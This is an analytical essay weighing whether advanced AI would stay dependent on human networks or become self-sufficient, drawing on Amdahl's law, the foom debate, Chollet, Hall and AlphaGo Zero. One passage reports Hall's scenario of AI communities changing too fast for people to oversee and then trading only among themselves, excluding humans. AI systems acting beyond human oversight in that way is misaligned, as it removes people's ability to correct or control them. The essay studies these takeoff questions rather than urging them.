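Some limits have nothing to do with brains. A builder can't put up the roof before the walls, however many workers are available. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the consequence for a job of fixed size:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here *p* is the share of the job that workers can do in parallel, and *N* is the number of workers. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, has to be done in sequence, so adding workers doesn't make it faster.

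Suppose a job would take one worker 100 weeks, including 5 weeks of steps that must be done in sequence. If 1,000 copies of an AI split the other 95 weeks of work, they would finish it in about 16 hours. The sequential steps would still take 5 weeks, so the whole job would go only 19.6 times faster, and no number of copies could make it more than 20 times faster. If each copy also worked ten times faster, the sequential steps would shrink too, and the overall speed-up would be ten times larger.

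| Copies | Speed-up at normal speed | Speed-up if each copy is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 196 |
| No limit | 20 | 200 |

The last column assumes that every sequential step consists of thinking. If half of those 5 weeks is spent waiting for a chemical reaction, which faster thinking doesn't shorten, then 1,000 fast copies finish the job only about 36 times as fast as one ordinary worker. Even infinitely many, infinitely fast copies could finish it at most 40 times as fast.

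Amdahl's law limits how soon a particular job can finish, but more copies of an AI can still do more work in the same time. A drug company with 1,000 copies could test more molecules instead of testing the same number sooner. If sequential steps take 5% of the time and all the copies work during the other 95%, they do about 950 times as much as one worker. So copies are more useful for broad searches than for long chains of reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) gives a small example from competitive programming, where refining answers in sequence was slightly more accurate than parallel thinking for the same amount of text.

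This limit certainly applies to AIs, but it gives them no reason to depend on a network, because a society also has to build the walls before the roof. If anything, sequential work favours one very fast thinker over many slow ones.

### The cost of working together

Amdahl's law is also optimistic, because it assumes that dividing a job among workers adds no work. If everyone in a group of *n* may need to talk to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten workers make 45 pairs, and 1,000 workers make 499,500. A central coordinator reduces this to roughly one link per worker, but then everyone may have to wait for the coordinator.

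These problems come from dividing the work, so AIs have them too. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested small teams of AI agents on coding tasks. The median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers assigned the work, but only 0.88 times as fast when the agents had to organise themselves. Agents that don't talk to each other avoid this problem, but they soon start to duplicate each other's work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved.

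Better communication could make coordination much easier. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, which would make many layers of management unnecessary. But they also note that as models grow, moving data between chips can take more time than the calculations. A large model runs on many chips, which its designers also have to coordinate, so Kosoy is only partly right to suggest that a machine could reduce coordination by doing all its thinking in one place.

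### Waiting for the world

An AI can propose a new drug in seconds, but testing it still means waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. Genewein and colleagues count such delays among the basic limits on any superintelligence, along with the time and energy it takes to build things and the limited precision of measurements. Simulations help where the underlying science is well understood, but living organisms, economies and the weather are too complex to simulate precisely for long.

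Adding researchers doesn't remove the delay caused by experiments. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, but they would still have to wait for their experiments. They might need fewer experiments if they chose better ones. How much time that would save depends on the field, and nobody has a good general estimate.

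### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Vinding's example of the knobs on an oil rig involves two kinds of knowledge that an AI can't get from books. One is tacit knowledge, such as how hard to turn a stiff valve. The other is local knowledge of a particular place and time, such as the fact that this valve has been sticking since Tuesday.

Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on because human communication is limited. A skilled worker can't copy the relevant part of her brain, so her apprentice has to practise for years. An AI would also need practice, or very good recordings of other people's practice, to learn the skill. But exact copying would then give the skill to every other copy of that AI, even if none of them could explain it, so the AI would have to learn it only once, while humans have to relearn it in every generation.

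Learning that first time may be harder than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else act is sometimes not enough to learn how to make decisions. If the rig worker turns the knob because she felt a vibration that no sensor recorded, the recording shows an AI that she turned it but not why, and the AI may learn to turn it at the wrong time. Better sensors would help, as Sotala expects, but only if somebody knows what to measure.

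Copying an AI helps much less with local knowledge than with tacit knowledge. A thousand copies in a data centre have no more information about the sticking valve than one does, and whatever they learned last month may be out of date. An AI needs its own sensors in the right place or an informant who is already there. Local knowledge is therefore a better reason than tacit knowledge to expect AI to keep depending on a network.

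### Reasons to specialise

People specialise partly because a lifetime is too short to learn everything, and this problem gets worse as knowledge accumulates, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge. This reason to specialise is much weaker for an AI, since one model can learn medicine, law and engineering, and all its copies can use what it learned.

Another reason doesn't depend on how much anyone can learn. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he'd had to spend his days farming, however many physics books he owned. An AI that knows everything still has limited chips and electricity, and whatever it uses for farming is unavailable for physics. Hall's argument that an AI would do better to buy what others make cheaply relies on this scarcity. Scarcity gives the AI a reason to trade, but it doesn't show that the AI couldn't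 manage without trade.

Current AI systems offer little evidence either way. According to Genewein and colleagues, the specialists in today's AI groups are often one general model with different instructions, and the groups tend to gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. If an AI made real specialists out of its own copies, it would have division of labour without outsiders, unless those copies count as separate agents.

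A limit supports the argument from networks only if it applies to AIs and gives them a reason to rely on others. Sequential steps and slow experiments delay a lone agent as much as a society, and the effort of coordinating is a reason to work alone. Local knowledge and scarce resources support the argument better, but an AI with enough sensors, factories and chips could avoid much of that dependence on others. The second step is therefore too strong as stated, because the limits that most clearly make people need other minds are the ones machines escape most easily. An AI would still need a great deal of equipment, which only the human economy can supply today.

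| Limit | Cause | Does it bind AI? | How sure can we be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime for learning | Biology | Mostly not | Fairly sure where data are plentiful, less so where they are scarce |
| One brain of fixed size | Biology | No, though chips and energy cost money | Very sure |
| No direct copying between minds | Biology | Not for trained skills, but largely yes for what today's models learn afterwards | Very sure about copying, unsure how soon models will share new learning |
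| Poor abstractions | Possibly too much bandwidth | Perhaps, and possibly more than it binds people | Very unsure |
| Sequential steps | The structure of the task | Yes, though faster thinking shortens some of them | Certain in principle, but the sequential share of most real jobs is unknown |
| Coordination costs | Dividing work among several parties | Yes, probably less than people | Fairly sure |
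| Physical experiments | The speed of physical processes | Yes | Very sure, except about how far simulation can replace them |
| Tacit knowledge | Skills that people can't put into words | Yes for the first copy, much less for the rest | Moderately sure |
| Local knowledge | Facts that someone has to observe on the spot | Yes, unless it has its own sensors there | Fairly sure |
| Too much for one mind to learn | Biology | Much less than people | Fairly sure |
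| Resources spent on one task are unavailable for another | Scarcity | Yes | Very sure that the cost exists, unsure that it would make an AI depend on others |

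## What is the case that AI will depend on a network, as people do?

Some writers expect AI to depend on a network, based on what ability consists of, the gains from trade, how minds fit their surroundings, or where AI systems get their knowledge. These reasons have little to do with the limits of human brains. Some concern how an AI acquires its abilities, and others what it would need afterwards.

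### Ability as a set of tools

Vinding's argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that ability consists of tools.
2. Most of the tools that matter belong to a whole society and not to any one brain.
3. A better artificial brain would improve only some of the tools that further progress requires.
4. So AI can't race far ahead unless much of the economy advances with it.

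Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, writes that the human brain is necessary for what people achieve but almost never sufficient. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that sums up countless activities. Nobody seems to fear that a country's GDP will explode once it reaches a certain level, and he sees no more reason to expect an explosion in intelligence.

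In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Vinding supports the third step with an example from Naam. Intel designs its next chips on computers that contain its current ones, so each improvement helps with the next. Despite this loop of self-improvement, Intel has grown more slowly as it has become larger, as have most large technology companies. Vinding argues that even if a million times as many agents were suddenly writing better software, chip production and energy would soon limit their progress, and improving those requires work across the whole economy.

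Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, answers the objection that humans' bigger brains seem to have taken us to the Moon. He attributes the gap between humans and chimps to two steps that can happen only once, which are first acquiring symbolic language and first acquiring cumulative technology. An AI could improve on today's physics, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to physics. Most of the gap opened long after the human brain evolved, between early humans and modern ones, who presumably had similar potential.

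The point about early humans is a good one, but it doesn't follow that the big steps are over. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. That person could not tell that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. People in 1517 had language, writing and thousands of years of accumulated technology, yet they were still that far behind us. Culture produced that gap, which supports Vinding's account of where ability comes from. But the size of the gap also suggests that something able to do five centuries of science quickly could get a long way ahead of us.

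Vinding also uses chess to argue that the best humans may be closer to the limits of ability than people assume. On the Elo scale, which predicts who will win, a beginner is rated about 300 and Magnus Carlsen has reached 2882, while estimates for a perfect machine are around 3600. So the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But chess has a ceiling because nobody can play better than perfectly, and we don't know of a similar ceiling just above human level in chip design or medicine. Vinding says chess is only one limited example.

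Sotala's 2017 reply concerns unwritten know-how, which seems to be the hardest kind of tool for an AI to obtain. He argues that machines are good at pattern recognition, and he describes cases where firms no longer needed the old know-how. Amazon's warehouses store goods in an order that makes little sense to people, and software directs workers to them. Sotala also mentions that DeepMind's AI made power use in Google's data centres 15% more efficient, even though engineers had already optimised the centres heavily. An AI that can reorganise a business doesn't have to learn how its employees used to run it.

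The reply is less effective against Vinding's fourth step, because Sotala himself expects firms to take decades to rebuild themselves around AI. Vinding predicts roughly the same pace of change for the economy.

### Why a capable AI would still trade

Hall's argument is about the best use of an AI's time:

1. An AI has limited computing power to spend on improving itself.
2. While it improves at one thing, the rest of the economy is improving at others.
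3. It therefore gains more by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest.
4. So the most effective AIs will be members of a community.

This holds even if the AI is better than everyone else at everything. Suppose it can produce either 100 chip designs or 50 machine parts in a day, while a human workshop can produce either one design or five parts. If the AI needs five parts, making them takes a tenth of its day and leaves time for 90 designs. If it instead buys the parts for one design each, it ends the day with 95 designs. The workshop gains too, because it gets five designs for a day's work instead of one.

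In the same example, though, the AI would lose only five designs out of 95 if the workshop closed. If there were a thousand such AIs and still only one workshop, the loss would be less than 0.01% of their total output. The AIs would have a reason to trade with people but would hardly need to. Today's AI systems can't make the parts at all, so for now the loss would be total, and we can't infer from Hall's argument how long that will last.

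Hall doesn't think trade would keep AIs at a human pace. The paper that makes his argument for trade also contains his scenario of a community of AIs growing to the equivalent of 5 billion people in a decade. He adds that a "cultural revolution" could sweep through such a community worldwide in minutes, too fast for people to oversee in real time. In *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, prhodes summarises the sequence. AIs trade with humans at first because there are few AIs and they can't make everything they need. Once there are enough AIs with enough technology, they trade only among themselves.

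So Hall's AIs would always depend on a network, but humans might belong to it only at the beginning. The need for physical work could keep humans in it longer. A commenter on Sotala's essay suggests that slow manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff within minutes or days, and might stretch a takeoff over several decades.

### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could suddenly leave everyone else behind, and MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In it, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor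 that the plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who came closer to carrying out such a plan than anyone else that he knows of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. It is hard to think of a team with a better head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

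Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled in time to see a modern computer. He argues that most tools need a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between competitors who share standards and can see each other's work, so they copy the best of it, which keeps the leader from getting too far ahead. Hanson thinks this leakage is the main reason that farming and industry produced less unequal results than some earlier innovations. He acknowledges that extreme inequality has precedents, since the ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth.

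Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart could improve a text editor, but his team still had to use it with the same brains. An AI that rewrote its own software would be improving its ability to make further improvements. Hanson answers that he doesn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

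One failed project can't settle this, especially one that ended partly because its funders lost interest. Hanson's point about small insights seems sound, but it is better evidence that innovation takes a lot of work than that many separate parties have to do the work. A company with thousands of AI copies could look for thousands of small improvements at once. Replacing users would be harder, because they try tools in hospitals, mines and kitchens and notice problems that nobody in the laboratory would think of. An AI would need some way to get that information, which is another example of local knowledge that copying doesn't supply.

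In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) groups a "local singularity", in which one small part of the economy races ahead of the rest, with space colonies and private law. He describes them all as dreams of needing the rest of the world unusually little, although the worldwide division of labour made people rich. He suggests that such dreams may appeal to us because we still picture the ideal home as a small, largely self-sufficient tribe. Even if he is right, this is a reason to examine the idea of a self-sufficient AI carefully, not evidence that it is wrong.

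### Intelligence that fits its surroundings

In November 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay that Chollet lists as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His argument, as it bears on networks, runs as follows:

1. Any intelligence is specialised for particular problems, in a particular body and environment.
2. Human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in culture and tools.
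3. So a superhuman brain placed in our world would achieve about as much as a smart person does.
4. So civilisation as a whole will go on improving AI, and no single AI will set off an explosion.

Chollet doubts that a human brain put into an octopus would survive for more than a few days. He says that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence, and that people with very high IQs don't achieve proportionally more than others. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

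In his point-by-point reply, Yudkowsky dismisses the theorem as irrelevant, because the real world is much more orderly than a random selection of possible worlds. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 67%. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing. But it does well with a coin of any fixed bias, even though the bias isn't given in advance. People are more general predictors than the rule because they can also use other patterns, such as alternating heads and tails. The theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than people.

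The reply about children seems equally good. Children have nearly always grown up around other people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them. Children's dependence on others therefore doesn't show how much a mind must get from a culture, or that an engineer couldn't design one that needed less. Yudkowsky also thinks we can learn little about machines by comparing clever and average people, because no human has had a brain 100 times the normal size or one that ran 10,000 times faster.

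Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents, and he doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent that knowledge alone and beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days. So a machine may not need a culture to do something that people can only do as a culture.

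Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and play as many practice games as it needs. An AI chemist can't practise against itself unless somebody already understands the chemistry well enough to simulate it. This difference seems important for any science that relies on experiments, though Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between what AlphaGo Zero learned and general reasoning.

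He does accept that bottlenecks exist. If AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but couldn't speed up everything else, he guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still fit 50 years of AI research into one. After MIRI's reply, Chollet still has a reasonable case that an AI's surroundings slow it down, but not that they hold it to the pace of human civilisation.

Yudkowsky also describes an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves with help from four chess masters. He takes this as evidence that human brains combine poorly when they can communicate only through speech and writing. This is only one game. Kasparov had learned chess from other people, but once he had, thousands of players working together failed to beat him.

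### Machines made of culture

The most recent version of the argument starts from how large AI models learn. It draws on two papers that share an author, James Evans:

1. Large models get their abilities from the recorded culture of millions of people.
2. Every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social organisation, and not from better individual minds.
3. So more powerful AI will come from better organised societies of people and machines, and a single giant mind is the wrong thing to expect.

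Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue for the first premise. They say that large models let people use information that other people have accumulated, and in a passage quoted by the blog Pixel Envy, they compare this with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. They think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains that culture always passes between minds through something outside them, such as speech, diagrams or demonstrations, and that a cultural technology changes how this happens, as printing did. He regards language models as a new way of retrieving information more than as minds. A later paper, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

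This is a useful description of what is in a model, but it doesn't rule out agents. An educated person's head is also full of information that other people accumulated, and that person is still an agent. Developers already build agents from large models that can sometimes do a research task lasting several hours, which a library can't do. Whether such an agent could work alone depends on what it can do with the information it got from people, and we can't learn that by comparing models with printing.

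The second premise comes from Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They trace a sequence in which primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy turned social intelligence into lasting institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. The accounting system, they write, was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect AI to continue the sequence, with billions of people and even more AI agents working in changing combinations. (They also cite experiments that found something like a debate inside single reasoning models.)

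The first item in the sequence fits badly. If primates in larger groups became more intelligent, then individual minds did improve, even if social life was the cause. Language and writing fit much better, but both helped people get around their individual limits. Writing is valuable to people because they forget things and die. The scribe needed a bureaucracy because no official could remember every delivery of grain, let alone calculate what they all meant for next year's prices. One computer could now hold all of the scribe's records and do the calculation, though somebody would still have to count the grain.

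So the history shows what worked for minds with short lives, small memories and slow communication. It contains no mind without those limits, which makes it weaker evidence that a society is necessary for any mind to become more capable. The sequence is also short, and all of it happened in one branch of the animal kingdom. Evans and colleagues make their prediction conditional, saying that AI will be plural and social if it follows the path of earlier transitions.

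### Does the idea of AGI assume a lone agent?

A related criticism is that people who discuss AGI treat intelligence as belonging to a single separate entity, and so assume self-sufficiency without arguing for it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind definitions of AGI and argues that every definition involves a choice about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another test is whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The paper also mentions disability advocates' complaint that standard intelligence tests ignore how people perform within a wider social setting.

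The money test shows how easily people can overlook the network a machine depends on. To pass, a machine would need banks, customers, suppliers and courts to enforce its contracts, but only the machine would get credit. Readers of the result might conclude that the machine could make a fortune by itself, although the test would show only that it could do so in a functioning economy.

This is a good reason to distrust claims of self-sufficiency that rest on test scores, but it isn't evidence that self-sufficiency is impossible. A definition doesn't determine what someone could build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a similar principle when they discuss whether AGI must think as humans do, which is that it is bad practice to answer open factual questions by definition. The principle applies equally whether people define intelligence as individual or social.

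### Learning from a network and depending on one

AI models learned from a network, but they may or may not have to keep depending on one. For humans, learning from a network is hard to separate from continuing to depend on it, because people die and their children are born knowing almost nothing, so each generation has to learn from the network again. That is why isolation could be so damaging to the Tasmanians, if Henrich is right about them.

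A trained model doesn't have to relearn its skills in this way. The original AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games, and after that it no longer needed the people who had played them. So the evidence that culture gives people nearly all their abilities is strong, but it doesn't by itself show that an AI would need culture after training. Neither does the evidence that large models consist of compressed culture.

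We could test whether an AI still depends on people by imagining that they stop supplying it with anything but leave it the equipment it already has. A present-day model would stop running as soon as the electricity failed. If it had its own power station, it would run until the chips wore out, but its knowledge of the world would slowly go out of date. An AI with its own sensors and chip factories might keep all its abilities but improve more slowly than before, because it would no longer have access to people's discoveries. Only an AI that could also make those discoveries itself would be fully individual.

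Hall's and Hanson's arguments apply to the later stages of this thought experiment because they concern what an agent gains from others after it has learned what they know. Vinding's point about chips and energy and Chollet's about bottlenecks also apply there. These are better reasons to expect continuing dependence than the arguments about chimpanzees or training data, but they mostly show that an AI would do better with a network than without one. To show that an AI would need a network, defenders of that view would have to identify something the AI could neither make nor find out for itself, however much equipment it had.

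## What is the case that an AI could be self-sufficient?

Nobody has built a machine that can operate without help from others, so people who think it is possible rely on indirect evidence. They point to how much humans gained from better brains, how inefficiently large groups work, how many subjects one AI model can learn, and how a program mastered the board game Go without studying human games. This evidence suggests that one mind could do much of what now takes many, but it is weaker evidence that such a mind could keep itself running.

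### From chimpanzees to humans

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that humans seemed to owe a great deal to having better-designed brains than chimpanzees. His argument, as it bears on self-sufficiency, goes like this:

1. Human brains are a modest improvement on chimpanzee brains.
2. The improvement had enormous effects, such as landing on the Moon.
3. Chimpanzees could not have done the same by cooperating, however many of them there were.
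4. So a modest improvement on human brains might achieve things that humans can't achieve by cooperating.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. He thinks most of the difference between them lies in how they work, because evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly. He also sees no sign that each new improvement took evolution much longer than the last, as it would have if the returns to intelligence were falling steeply.

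The paper supports the third step with a thought experiment in which chimpanzees' brains are wired together so that skills pass directly between them. Even then, the chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. This seems right, because pooling the thoughts of many minds doesn't help if none of them can have the necessary thought.

Hanson replied in 2008 that the human advantage looked like a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture, and Vinding later argued much the same. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed a threshold of this kind, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way across, rather than 10% or 0.03%. People still can't copy skills into each other or redesign their own brains.

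He also says he could be wrong if going from sharing no knowledge to sharing some matters far more than going from some to perfect sharing. In that case, a thousand people who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand AIs that share everything might still lose to a hundred million ordinary people. He objects that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if most of the benefit came from that first step.

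Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different reply in a 2018 essay on how fast AI might take off, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. Passing on knowledge greatly helps a group but does little for the individual who does it. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for a long time, and ability could rise abruptly once they evolved. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find such changes earlier and make steadier progress.

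Ngo doubts that developers are so thorough. He puts a very rough 30% probability on them continually pursuing every simple, powerful improvement, and points out that the field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. The value of culture may also rise abruptly regardless of what evolution selects for. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it lasts about ten generations on average before someone gets it wrong, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replies that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

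Yudkowsky has since replied to Christiano that evolution turned an ape into a human by adding fairly few genes, so some small change must bring ability in many areas at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. This is a good reason to think such changes exist, but it doesn't show whether AI developers will find one suddenly or approach it gradually.

Christiano's reply is mostly about how suddenly AI will improve, so it doesn't refute the third step. AI could improve smoothly and still end up able to do what no network of humans can. Smooth progress would still help forecasters, because they could extrapolate from earlier improvements.

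The comparison has another weakness as evidence for self-sufficiency. A wild chimpanzee finds its own food and makes its own simple tools, while most modern humans would struggle to do either. Humans are the one case in which better brains led to an enormous gain in power, and they also came to depend on each other more than any other ape does.

### Quality against quantity

In his 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually create the others, but that a quality superintelligence might solve problems that the other two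 could not solve in practice.

The argument from quality is as follows:

1. Adding people to a society raises its ability much less than proportionally.
2. Humanity as a whole is therefore less far ahead of one person than its numbers suggest.
3. So one AI could surpass humanity without having billions of times a person's ability.

Kosoy made the opening claim in the comments on Sotala's essay. Kosoy gives no figures, but an invented formula shows how much they would matter. Suppose N people are N^*k* times as able as one person. With a world population of 8 billion, humanity is 8 billion times as able as one person if *k* is 1, about 89,000 times if *k* is 0.5, and only about 300 times if *k* is 0.25. Nobody knows the right value of *k*, or whether one number could describe ability at everything from chess to farming.

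Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from computing power. He suspects that a well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity applies to any one scientific problem. That amount is less than the total for all 7 billion human brains, which is about 10²⁶ operations a second if every firing synapse is counted, because most people aren't scientists, scientists don't work all day, and each of them spends years learning what others already know.

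Yudkowsky again cites Kasparov's online chess win as evidence that people combine poorly. Kasparov's opponents chose their moves by vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Although they lost, Yudkowsky says they played far better together than the best of them could have alone. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading their online discussions, and that this substantially weakens the evidence.

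Yudkowsky also believes that science has not sped up much despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, though he admits he sees most fields only from a distance. This could be because the problems are getting harder or because each discovery has to wait for earlier ones. He concedes that in either case, extra computing power wouldn't help AIs much more than extra colleagues help people. He prefers to blame human institutions and habits, which an AI might not share.

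This argument seems stronger for a single problem than for a whole society. The five-thousandth voter on a chess team adds little because the others are already doing the same job, whereas the first dentist in a town adds a great deal. Societies are powerful partly because their members do different things. A machine much better at physics than any group would still need someone, or something, to maintain its cooling system.

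### One system that knows what the specialists know

An AI might avoid some of this need by being its own physicist, dentist and cooling engineer:

1. People consult specialists mainly because nobody has time to learn every subject.
2. One model can learn from what specialists in every subject have written.
3. So the model may not need to consult them.

This is largely convincing for written knowledge, but it extends to unwritten know-how only if someone has recorded that know-how in another form. Vinding's examples include reading other people's faces, yet Sotala noted in 2017 that computers already outperformed people at recognising faces and were starting to match them at recognising emotions. No one had to write down how to do this, because photographs contained the information.

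However, this requires many recordings. Sotala cites a rule of thumb from 2016 that a deep learning system needs at least 10 million labelled examples to match or exceed human performance. There are that many photographs of faces, but an unusual fault in one model of pump may have happened only a dozen times. Today's models can often learn a new task from a few examples, so that figure is too pessimistic for many purposes. But a model still can't learn from a fault that nobody recorded.

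A capable AI could also identify gaps in its information and try to fill them. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the system managing power in Google's data centres could identify where it lacked data, so DeepMind might ask Google to install more sensors. People would have to install those sensors.

### Learning without human examples

All the knowledge in the previous argument comes from people. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, seems to show that a machine can sometimes do without it:

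1. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and surpassed what people had learned over thousands of years.
2. So an AI can master at least some subjects without inheriting a culture's knowledge of them.
3. It may therefore be able to master others in the same way, and to keep improving where human knowledge ends.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains how the program taught itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a forecast of who will win, *v*. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations in about 0.4 seconds. The search favours moves that have scored well so far and moves that it has seldom tried but to which the network gives a high probability. It then outputs its own move probabilities, **π**, which usually favour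 much stronger moves than the network does by itself.

After each game, the program knows the actual result, *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first part is large when the network predicts the wrong winner. The second is large when the network gives low probability to the moves the search favoured. The last part penalises very large internal numbers, which helps keep the network from just memorising its games. As the network learns to imitate the search, it guides the next search better, and the network then learns from that improved search.

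AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training.

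AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge of how to play Go well, but it still relied heavily on human knowledge of how to build a program that learns Go. DeepMind's researchers supplied the rules, the scoring, the search procedure and the design of the network. Two improvements to that design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The search mattered even more. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it.

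Its successor, AlphaZero, used one design to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first program to show that a general approach could also be strong, and reports that it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries of the Go board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading program. AlphaZero still learned each game separately and needed the exact rules of each.

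In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge of each field, and components from many specialised firms, to keep any one project from getting far ahead of the others. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of Go knowledge, and one laboratory built it from a fairly simple design. Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

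Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools. He doubted that one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He also estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI as capable as people in all areas might take centuries.

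That estimate looks much too long now that one model can write software, summarise medical papers and prove theorems. But such models learned most of what they know from human writing, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. Developments since 2017 therefore support Yudkowsky's view of how general a simple design can be, but also the network view of where general ability comes from.

The exact rules of Go also made an enormous amount of practice possible. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. Someone playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Yudkowsky grants that Go is a closed system, but points out that people also had all the information they needed and still took centuries to learn the game. This is a fair point about how slowly people learn, but sciences that rely on experiments would still need them.

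Researchers have since extended the method beyond games. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues described Absolute Zero, in which a language model invents small programming puzzles and tries to solve them. The model is rewarded most for puzzles it can solve only occasionally, and a computer checks its answers by running the code. It improved at programming and mathematics without any puzzles from people, although it had already learned from a lot of human text. In R-Zero, also from 2025, the model made up mathematics problems and treated its own most common answer to each as correct. Those answers became less reliable as the problems got harder.

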